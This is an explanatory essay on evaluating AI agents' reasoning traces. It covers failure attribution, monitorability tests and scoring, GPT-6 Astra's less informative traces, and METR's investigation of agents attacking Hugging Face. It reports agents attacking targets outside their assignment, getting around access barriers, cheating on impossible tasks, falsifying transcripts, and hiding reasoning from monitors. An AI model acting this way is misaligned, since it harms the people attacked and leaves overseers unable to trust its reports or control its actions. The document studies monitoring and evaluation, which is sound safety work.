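Suppose an agent must order enough shelves for the library and again has to get the number of loans from the lending desk. The 87 books need four shelves that hold 24 each, and the library already has three, so the agent should order one more. Here are two invented examples of how the agent could go wrong.

| Stage | The agent misreads the record | The agent never looks |
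|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | I need the desk's figure before I can order | I need the desk's figure before I can order |
| Action | Opens the desk's record | None |
| Result | Loans today: 15. Loans this week: 40 | None |
| Reasoning | 40 lent and 80 donated, so 72 − 40 + 80 = 112 | Probably 10 lent and 20 donated, so 72 − 10 + 20 = 82 |
| Action | Orders two shelves | Orders one shelf |

The first agent consulted a real source and calculated correctly, but it misread the result and carried the error into an order that costs money. The second acted against its own stated reasoning and guessed a number it could have checked. Its order was still correct because 82 books also need four shelves, so a test that checks only the final state of the library would pass the agent.

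Similar failures occur in real trajectories. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop assistant that looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, which contradicted the tool's response. In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to delete a payment card from several apps. The agent deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored it.

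Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, found that agents could often do operations they had failed at. One agent had collected all the right handling times for customer service cases but calculated the wrong average. When the researchers gave the model only the list of times and asked for the average, it consistently answered correctly. They blame the irrelevant text that fills an agent's context. That may well be the reason, but the isolated question was also easier because it told the model which operation to perform and which numbers to use.

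An agent's actions can also fail to follow from its thoughts. To identify a contradiction, a grader has to compare the purpose stated in the thought with the action that follows. Verma and colleagues found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took directly after writing a thought were invalid in the game, as were 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. These figures do not measure contradiction, because an agent can try to do what it planned and still use a command that the game rejects.

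### More reasoning or another look

Jiang and colleagues tested whether asking an agent to think again before it acts would remedy these errors. They applied Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own output, to each action that would change the environment. They compared this with their own method, in which a second agent looks up relevant facts before the action goes ahead. The table gives GPT-5-mini's success rates in percent.

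| Tasks | ReAct | ReAct with self-criticism | ReAct with facts looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, moderate | 63.7 | 60.1 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld, harder | 42.0 | 40.1 | 62.6 |
| ALFWorld | 70.6 | 62.4 | 78.0 |

Self-criticism lowered success on all three sets of tasks. In the revised trajectories, the model often made a wrong assumption about the environment and then confidently rejected an action because of it. Self-criticism and looking things up both use extra model calls, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gains from looking things up. Used alone, an instruction to explore at the start slightly lowered success on the moderate tasks, to 61.9%, perhaps because it was not yet clear which facts later actions would require.

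An early misjudgement can also affect how an agent uses later evidence. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. In one experiment, they changed the order of investigation to follow the path from the symptoms to the true cause, without giving the agents new information. The share of faults for which most of an agent's runs found the cause rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. They take this as evidence that early wrong beliefs persist. However, they needed to know the true cause to choose the order, and the agents may have learned from the order where to look.

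### What annotators mark

Researchers mark different things when they sort failed trajectories. Song and colleagues collected 142 failed runs with 3,656 turns between agent and environment, from airline, retail, file-system, medical and customer-management tasks. They divided each task into subtasks and marked the first subtask that failed, ignoring errors the agent had corrected. Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in 170 runs and then choose the earliest one from which the agent did not recover.

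*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. It sorts failures into ten types, grouped under reasoning, control flow and action. One type, action mismatch, occurs when an agent's actions contradict its reasoning, as when the second library agent failed to look up the number. Another, context miss, occurs when the agent overlooks relevant information from earlier in the run.

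The same library error can therefore be labeled in several ways. For the agent that never looked, Song and colleagues would probably label the error a failure to gather information, while Barke and colleagues might label it invented information. Neither label is wrong, so it makes little sense to compare how often two studies found "reasoning errors" without also comparing their definitions.

The critical failures in the 170 runs also varied with the kind of work. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each category was the critical failure.

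| Critical failure | Retail service (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and file tasks (44) | Runs from two earlier datasets (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Departed from the instructions or plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Had too little information about the request | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented, altered or omitted information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
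| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Met a safety or access restriction | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| Met a system fault | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Of the 170 critical failures across all the runs, about 31% were misread tool outputs and one was an invalid tool call. A program can easily detect an invalid call, but detecting a misreading requires comparing the tool's output with what the agent wrote about it.

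To check the labels, Barke and colleagues had three people annotate the same 30 runs. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, much higher than most of the agreement figures for judging reasoning steps. The annotators had apparently helped develop the categories, so newcomers might agree less. Annotators who agree on a category may also disagree on the step, which was often difficult to choose because the 44 web and file runs contained 295 failures. Annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run on average.

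Song and colleagues count 53 failures for GPT-4.1. The agent mishandled a tool's output in 14, failed to find information in 13, and ran out of turns or tokens in 12. It failed to follow the user's instructions in seven, broke a workplace rule in four, and lost track of where it was in three. Ten of the 13 failures to find information came from the medical tasks, where a tool returned only part of a patient's history. These figures come from the paper's table of counts, which some percentages in its text do not match, including retail shares that add up to more than 100%.

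### Missing or overlooked?

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from each of their two benchmarks to see whether agents more often lacked the information they needed or overlooked information they already had. Better searching should help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

| Cause | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
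| The agent had the information and overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
| Another cause | 9 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the AppWorld runs and a script labelled the ALFWorld runs, so no person assigned either set of labels. The script counts information as overlooked if the agent saw enough of the right objects but never picked one up, or picked one up but never delivered it. This definition is very broad, and poor planning could cause the same result, so the 20 out of 30 is probably too high. With only 30 runs per benchmark, even accurate labels would give rough percentages.

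Jha and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their computer-fault cases. The agents seldom ignored evidence that was in their context. Far more often, they never fetched the evidence they needed, either because they did not examine the faulty component or because they did not yet know what would be relevant. The difference may come from the environments, since a household game has few objects to find, while a large computer system produces far more records than an agent can read.

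### How accurately programs find the decisive step

Because reading trajectories takes so long, researchers have built programs to find the decisive step. Barke and colleagues' system generates checks from the tool descriptions, any rules for the task and the trajectory. A check might require that the number of T-shirts the agent reports match the number in the tool's output. A judge model then uses the failed checks as evidence when it chooses the decisive step. The table compares the system's best results with those of GPT-5 reading the trajectory without this evidence.

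| Kind of run | Median length in steps | Correct step, GPT-5 judge alone | Correct step, best version of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Runs from two earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Accuracy on cloud incidents is high in large part because they are short. A random choice among three steps would be right a third of the time. On the two longest kinds of run, the system usually chose the wrong step. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the best version differed between kinds of run and the researchers identified it using the same runs on which they measured the gains.

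Barke and colleagues also compared their system with a method from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs annotated by people. After they adapted that method to look for the first unrecoverable failure, it found the right step in 18.8% of the retail runs and 32.6% of those from earlier datasets. The Who&When method was designed for other records and another target, so this is not a clean comparison of methods. In one run, Who&When marks a web browsing failure from which the agent recovered by switching to a file reader, while Barke and colleagues mark a later error, when the agent invented a file path.

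Bi and colleagues report that their system found the annotated step in 22% to 34% of the Who&When runs from hand-built agent systems and in 25% to 78% of those from automatically generated systems. The annotated step may not be the one that made the run fail. Bi and colleagues note that Who&When typically marks the first possible mistake, which a capable agent may later repair.

A judge can miss the original error when a later failure is more conspicuous. In one web task, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked it and it gave an unsupported answer. Human annotators marked the mistake about the download, but Barke and colleagues' system focused on the blocked step. A developer who relied on that diagnosis might adjust the filter without fixing the original error.

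### Success once and success every time

An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then over k attempts

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success every time) = pᵏ

The first quantity measures whether the agent can do the task at all, and the second whether a user can rely on it. An average success rate does not distinguish them. For example, two agents can each succeed on 70% of attempts, one because it has a 70% chance on every task, and the other because it always succeeds on seven tasks in ten and always fails on the rest.

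| Result over three attempts | 70% chance on every task | Always right on 70% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 97% | 70% |
| Success in most attempts | 78% | 70% |
| Success every time | 34% | 70% |

Jha and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the ReAct agents they tested, diagnosed 89% of the computer faults correctly in at least one run, 74% in most runs and only 51% in every run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between at least one run and most runs was 32 percentage points. The paper also reports a recall of 13.81% in a single run for the best ReAct agent. That figure must use a different criterion, since an agent that is right in every run on 51% of the cases is right at least 51% of the time, so the gaps are easier to interpret than the absolute rates.

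One success in several attempts is enough when checking is easy and failed attempts do no harm. A programmer can generate ten versions of a function and keep the one that passes a reliable set of tests. An operator with ten diagnoses of a server failure, however, may have to change the live system to find out which is right. A majority vote can help with diagnoses, but not with actions that take effect as soon as the agent performs them, as when three library agents each order a shelf and the library receives all three.

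### Correcting the step and running the task again

A log of a failed run shows where an error appears, but not whether the run failed because of it. Another error might have ruined the run anyway, or the agent might have been about to recover. To find out, an experimenter can return the environment to its state at the suspected step, correct the step and let the agent continue. Since agents vary between attempts, the experimenter also needs restarts from the same point with the error left in:

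effect of the correction = success rate after the corrected step − success rate after the original step

Suppose the first library agent restarts from its misreading of the desk's record, 20 times with the error left in and 20 times with it corrected. If it orders the right number of shelves in 2 runs with the error and 16 without it, correcting the error raises the success rate by 70 percentage points. If it succeeds in 14 and 16, the misreading had little influence, and the original failure was mostly due to bad luck later in the run. A single successful rerun could not distinguish these cases.

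Bi and colleagues build a dataset of failures with known causes. They take runs in which an agent succeeded, insert a fault such as a repeated step or an early stop, and keep the cases in which the task then fails. This gives much better evidence of cause than reading a log, although inserted faults may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own.

Song and colleagues tested their diagnoses by changing the tools and rerunning the tasks. One change made the medical tool show the agent how many of a patient's records it had not yet seen. GPT-4.1's failures to find information on the medical tasks then fell from ten to zero, but its total failures fell only from 11 to five. Agents that now read the full history sometimes ran out of tokens, a problem which the earlier failures had hidden. Across all five kinds of task and three models, the changes raised the success rate by an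 average of 11.8 percentage points on the tasks the researchers had analysed and 7.0 points on tasks they had set aside.

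## What laboratories report about traces in use

Developers can read traces from far more runs than outside researchers can collect, and many of those runs come from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model came out in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had originally given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Comparisons on this scale can measure rare behaviour. OpenAI's monitor flagged a serious violation in about six of every 10,000 Astra tasks, so a researcher who ran 100 tasks would probably see none.

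Outsiders can rarely check such figures without the raw traces, and even invited testers get limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days but could see its traces on only two. It compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's traces. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from its long simulated cybersecurity runs.

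### Three kinds of monitorability test

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads part of the record and answers a question about what the first model did.

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something added to the input affected the answer | A note in the library question says that the answer is 171 |
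| Process | Which steps the model took to reach a solution | Only certain theorems can solve a mathematics problem, and the monitor has to identify them |
| Outcome property | Whether the model's behaviour has a certain property | No honest solution to a coding task exists, and the monitor has to tell whether the model cheated |

Each design gives the experimenter some independent knowledge of the truth. In a process test, for instance, a model that solves the problem must have used one of the few possible routes, unless it guessed or remembered the answer.

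Guan and colleagues released many of the tests. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers ran them on Beam and on GLM-5.3-Flash, which they chose partly because it shows its full trace. They used the same monitor for both models, which matters because a better monitor can raise a model's score even if its traces stay the same.

### How the score works

When every response has a known label, the score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. It is the square of the geometric mean of the two shares. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero.

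Intervention tests need a different rule, since nobody can tell whether a hint caused one particular answer or the model would have given it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the formula. Let p₁ be the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

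score = min(1, D/R) × √(T₀ × T₁)

R is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint can have caused. D is the share of those answers that the monitor flags. T₀ is the share of responses to prompts without the hint that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and T₁ is the same share for responses where the prompt included the hint but the model gave another answer. The score covers only questions on which the hint made the hinted answer more common.

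Suppose the note in the library question raises the share of answers of 171 from 15% to 60%, so R is 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the answers of 171, D/R is 0.80. With T₀ = 0.95 and T₁ = 0.90, the score is 0.74.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rule assumes the best case for the monitor. Suppose that the note caused 75 of a given 100 of the 171 answers. The monitor flags 60 of the 100. If all 60 are among the 75, it has caught 80% of the answers that the note caused. But it might have flagged all 25 of the other answers and only 35 of the 75, in which case it has caught 47%. The data can't show where between these limits the true rate lies.

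The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on logic questions with hinted answers rose by 12.45 points under the upper limit but fell by 6.22 points under the lower one.

### Longer traces and visible actions

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and OpenAI found the same pattern when it tested Astra and Sol. Monitors given the trace also did substantially better than those given only actions and final answers.

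Monitorability depends on more than the length of a trace. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though its traces were shorter on every test.

Some violations are easier than others to detect from a model's actions alone. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. But if a model deliberately does badly on a test, its actions may look just like those of a model that lacks the ability.

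### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

A monitor that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, as did a monitor that read everything. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

Most of the decline comes from traces that are short or almost empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra writes much less than Sol and often omits the evidence the monitor needs. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. This comparison helps identify the cause, but someone who runs Astra at medium effort still gets the short traces.

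The gap remained even in long traces on two tests, one of which involved patients' opinions in health questions. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of it, as in Young's experiments, where some traces presented the professor's answer as independently reached. Astra's final answers to the health questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a model's answers can become more open about an influence even when its traces become less open.

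Wording also made a difference. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Some differences between the models came from the monitor's mistakes. For instance, it flagged some coding runs in which Sol had not cheated, because the traces described temporary hacks that Sol later removed.

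Astra can also do more than Sol without a trace. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the mathematics competition problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and Sol half of those that take 3.6 minutes. Astra's figure may be too high if the problems were in its training data. Emmons and colleagues had argued that a model cannot hide reasoning that it needs to write down. If Astra needs to write down less, their argument applies to fewer tasks.

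Astra also has more control than Sol over the form of its traces. OpenAI told the models, for example, to use only lowercase letters in their reasoning. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied with such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When told to evade monitoring, Astra generally did so better than Sol, but it showed no ability to conceal reasoning that a task required it to write out.

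### Fewer violations, but partly counted from traces

In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra broke fewer rules than Sol. For the Codex comparison, OpenAI kept the earlier part of each real conversation, had both models write the next turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged serious violations, which OpenAI defines as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

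The fall in monitorability may have contributed to this result, because OpenAI identified the violations by judging the models' traces. If Astra behaved like Sol but wrote less incriminating traces, it would still receive fewer flags. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a violation by Astra as one by Sol. That would be a large drop, but the monitorability scores can't rule it out because they come from other tasks.

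Tests that measure the models' actions give better support for the improvement. In one test, the models encountered a barrier such as an access-denied message. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

A model might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Astra's traces showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the tasks where neither model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this check misses any suspicion that a model does not write down. In Apollo's tests at maximum effort, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

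Traces can also show that a model did not simply overlook the limits of its assignment. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. AISI examined traces from a subset of runs that were more likely to produce such attacks. In all of them, Astra considered the limits of its assignment, though it often also considered that the environment might be simulated.

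### Does Astra reason in internal loops?

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer. The Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reported that several specialists worried less about Astra itself than about other developers taking the method further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

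A looped transformer runs each token's activations through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. Raschka, a writer on model architecture, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. The theorems about depth suggest why this might reduce the need for a trace: the model can do more consecutive steps per token without writing them out. But a looped model can still write a trace, and a conventional model with 44 different layers would do as much unseen computation per token.

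OpenAI's safety overview does not mention loops. In the system card's discussion of monitorability, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces, but it does not describe the architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stated that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but he points out that extra ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of loops, which implies some use. It is therefore plausible, but not officially confirmed, that Astra uses loops.

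If Pachocki's figure is right, loops could have added only modestly to Astra's depth since GPT-4. By comparison, a model runs its whole network 1,000 times to write a trace of 1,000 tokens.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of loops directly. They used Ouro, a family of small open models that can run with different numbers of loops on the same weights. On eight kinds of task, they supplied a hint or an extra condition and checked whether the model acknowledged using it in its trace. In some runs, they also told the model to conceal that use. The table shows monitorability scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model under that instruction, on the three tasks where the score fell.

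| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no comparable decline. Neither the models' success rates nor the length of their output fully explained the falls. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with conventional models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor.

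The evidence is still limited. Ouro runs four loops by default, so eight is an unusual setting, and the logic result comes from at most 50 questions with four responses each. The study's score also uses the generous upper limit that Fu and colleagues criticise. The study shows that extra loops can make concealment easier on some tasks, but it is a poor guide to a model as large as Astra.

### When training rewards a clean trace

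Training can make a trace less informative, whatever the model's architecture. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and subtracts 1 if the trace mentions a plan to cheat. If a model can solve the task honestly 30% of the time, its honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.3. Cheating earns 0 if the model writes down its plan and 1 if it doesn't. If the model ever cheats without writing down the plan, reinforcement learning will make it do so more often.

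Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor detects cheating in coding tasks more effectively when it can read the model's trace than when it sees only actions and outputs. As Fu and colleagues recount, Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against such a monitor can encourage it to conceal its cheating. A developer who penalises suspicious traces may therefore lose the best evidence of cheating and mistake the cleaner traces for better behaviour.

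Developers can avoid this direct pressure by hiding the trace from the automated graders that assign rewards. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's traces, but it does not guarantee that no grader saw one. Even if graders never see the traces, indirect pressure may remain because the same weights produce the trace and the answer. Training a model to give tactful answers could therefore make its traces more tactful too.

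Astra's control over its traces increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. The increase correlated with Astra's growing ability to work without a trace, but OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Pachocki expects trace monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Fu and colleagues tried to make traces more informative by training models to describe how added information affected them. In the first method, the model learned from a fixed set of examples written by a copy of itself with extra guidance. In the second, a teacher with extra guidance gave feedback on the model's own responses. The third used a monitor's judgements as a reward. All three methods generally raised both versions of the monitorability score. One risk is that a model learns to say that every hint influenced it, including those that made no difference.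 The score penalises false alarms when the model does not give the hinted answer. But if the model would have given that answer anyway, a false acknowledgement of the hint counts as a successful detection.

### Reading the traces after an attack

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

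METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents' traces and messages support this reading, although the attack alone might suggest that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had developed a cheat for every task within four hours. But they thought that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents' actions alone would hardly have revealed this mistaken belief.

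The conclusion is stronger than one drawn from a single trace because it fits the agents' reasoning, their messages to one another and their actions. The traces also show that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

Some of the evidence was unreliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. The investigators could not explain why many of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July.

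The published report contains less evidence than the investigators saw. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the traces, whereas METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others, though it was not always sure what the original wording meant. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its wish to keep developers willing to invite investigators influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

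The traces can show what the agents were considering when they attacked, but not which part of their training made them willing to do it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour in such cases, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training.

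## How to build an evaluation that tests the reasoning

An evaluator should start from the decision that the results will inform, because it determines what, if anything, they need to learn from the reasoning. METR's investigators read traces to find out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A teacher who wants a model to write worked solutions needs to know whether the steps are right. A programmer with a reliable set of tests may not need the traces.

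### Which decisions need the trace

Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to treat valid and faithful traces as goals in their own right. They argue that a right answer can come from memory, a familiar association between words, or a search through intermediate steps, and that we can't tell which from accuracy alone. They grade claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. Level 0 evaluations report only final answers, Level 1 evaluations also publish traces but don't test them, and Level 2 evaluations check the steps. They accept that traces can be unfaithful, but think researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than ignore traces.

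One measure of faithfulness is the share of targeted edits to a reasoning trace that change the final answer as expected. This tests whether the answer depends on the trace, but not whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues require only that a monitor can use the trace to detect how the model behaved. Even a trace full of bad reasoning can meet this standard. Suppose an agent miscalculates how many shelves the library needs and also writes that it will alter the order log to hide an earlier mistake. A monitor can detect the tampering from the trace even though the arithmetic is wrong.

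Evaluators can also reasonably ignore the trace when a program can easily check each answer and a wrong answer does no harm before it is checked. Level 0 evidence is then enough if the check covers everything that matters and the questions are new to the model. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that every reasoning benchmark include a generator of fresh questions, which protects against memorisation equally well whether the test scores final answers or traces.

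Each position suits some decisions and not others.

| Decision | What to test |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model to write code that a reliable set of tests will check | Final answers on new problems |
| Using a model's solutions in teaching, or inside a longer proof | Whether the steps are valid |
| Letting users correct a step and rely on the revised answer | Whether the trace is load-bearing |
| Relying on a monitor to catch an agent that cheats | Monitorability for cheating |
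| Telling an applicant why a system refused a loan | Whether the trace is faithful |

For the loan decision, the evaluator has to choose particular details, such as the applicant's name or postcode, vary them, and check whether the trace mentions any effect they have on the decision.

The evaluator should also write down the claim in a form that the results could show to be false. "This model reasons well" is too vague, because it is consistent with almost any result. A testable claim specifies the questions, the property and the threshold, as in "On new school mathematics problems, at least 90% of this model's right answers contain no uncorrected false step."

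### Five conditions for the same question

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes comparing five conditions on the same item to test whether a trace affects the answer. Boman has not yet reported results from this design, but it combines several of the earlier experiments so that their results are easier to compare. Here is the design for the library question.

| Condition | What the model has before it answers |
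|---|---|
| Direct answer | Only the question |
| Own trace | Whatever steps it writes |
| Supplied correct trace | The shelves hold 72 books. After lending 15, the library has 57. The donation is twice 15, which is 30. |
| Corrupted trace | The same text, ending in "which is 40" |
| Irrelevant trace | Equally long working about the price of train tickets |

The differences in accuracy between these conditions have different meanings.

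| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Own trace and direct answer | The total effect of writing a trace, with its benefits and harms combined |
| Supplied correct trace and own trace | How much accuracy the model loses because its own steps are worse |
| Supplied correct trace and corrupted trace | The effect of the one fact that changed |
| Supplied correct trace and irrelevant trace | The benefit of relevant content, with length held equal |
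| Irrelevant trace and direct answer | The effect of extra text, which may help or distract |

Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right when it answers directly and 70% with its own trace. If it gets 95% with the supplied correct trace, its main weakness is finding the steps, and better training on how to solve such problems might help. If it still gets 70%, it has trouble getting from correct steps to the right answer. If the irrelevant trace also brings it to 70%, extra computation could explain the whole gain over answering directly.

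The supplied trace should stop before it states the answer, or the test will partly measure copying. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited traces that Qwen3-4B had written for HotpotQA questions, then had the model answer with all the evidence still available. Replacing the right answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 51.1% of the answers wrong, while deleting a step made only 11.1% wrong. Rewording the trace made about 3% wrong, which is a useful baseline. To provide this baseline, Boman's design needs a reworded correct trace as a sixth condition.

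One kind of edit is not enough to show that a trace has no effect on the answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) corrupted what traces stated about functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts. This had little influence on the answers, but replacing the whole trace changed about 30% of the answers that had been right. Corrupting the same facts in the question had more influence than corrupting them in the trace. An evaluation needs this comparison too, because an answer that does not depend on a fact will stay the same when the fact is corrupted, even if the model uses the trace.

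Supplied text can influence reasoning models. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), text inserted into the thinking section steered models away from an item that they otherwise mentioned in over 99% of their responses. With the inserted text, the item appeared in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' responses, and in about 26% or 44% of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the kind of text. But Macar and colleagues found that a model may respond differently to inserted sentences than to text it would have written itself, so the evaluator should include some steps resampled from the model.

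The evaluator also has to decide whether the model must answer immediately after the supplied text or may continue writing. An immediate answer shows the text's influence more directly. Letting the model continue is closer to normal use, because it can then correct the 40. The same rule should apply to all the supplied traces.

### Drawing the samples

Every condition needs several samples per question, because a model can change its answer by chance. Fu and colleagues drew eight with the added information and eight without it. When they compared a model before and after training, they used only the questions that were usable for both versions. Otherwise, a model could seem to improve just because the harder questions had dropped out.

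Selecting and scoring questions on the same samples creates another bias, as it did in Hakim's test of shorter answers. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a cross-fit filter to their published code to reduce the influence of chance. This approach uses one part of the samples to choose the questions and another to calculate the score.

### Marking without knowing the result

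Whoever marks the steps should not know whether the final answer was right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of judge models. A judge with this bias ignores errors in the steps and considers only the result.

Withholding information from a judge may work better than telling the judge to disregard it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the influence of earlier scores, though the paper tested these remedies on only one combination of model and task. A false assessment can also sway a judge that has checked the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected a database after an agent had moved it. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false "expert" assessment. That judge deferred to the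 expert and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99.

In their training method, Fu and colleagues use one call to the judge model to assess the answer without the trace, and another to assess the trace without the answer. A trace often ends by stating the answer, so the evaluator has to remove that sentence too. A good marker may still work out whether the reasoning leads to the right result, and on olympiad problems even experts may need a reference solution. Those experts can mark each trace once without the solution and once with it, and the evaluator can report how many marks changed.

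A program is better than either kind of marker where the problems allow it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used generated school mathematics problems whose traces a program could check, and separately compared each stated answer with the true value. When problems required more than a certain number of operations, a growing share of the right answers came with invalid traces. A test with only short problems could miss this.

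Nwadike and colleagues suggest two ways to turn the marks into a score. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is valid. If one trace has three valid steps out of four and another has ten out of ten, the step validity rate is 87.5% and the verified solution rate is 50%. The verified solution rate suits finished solutions. On raw traces, where models often correct themselves, counting only the errors that the model never repaired makes more sense.

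### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

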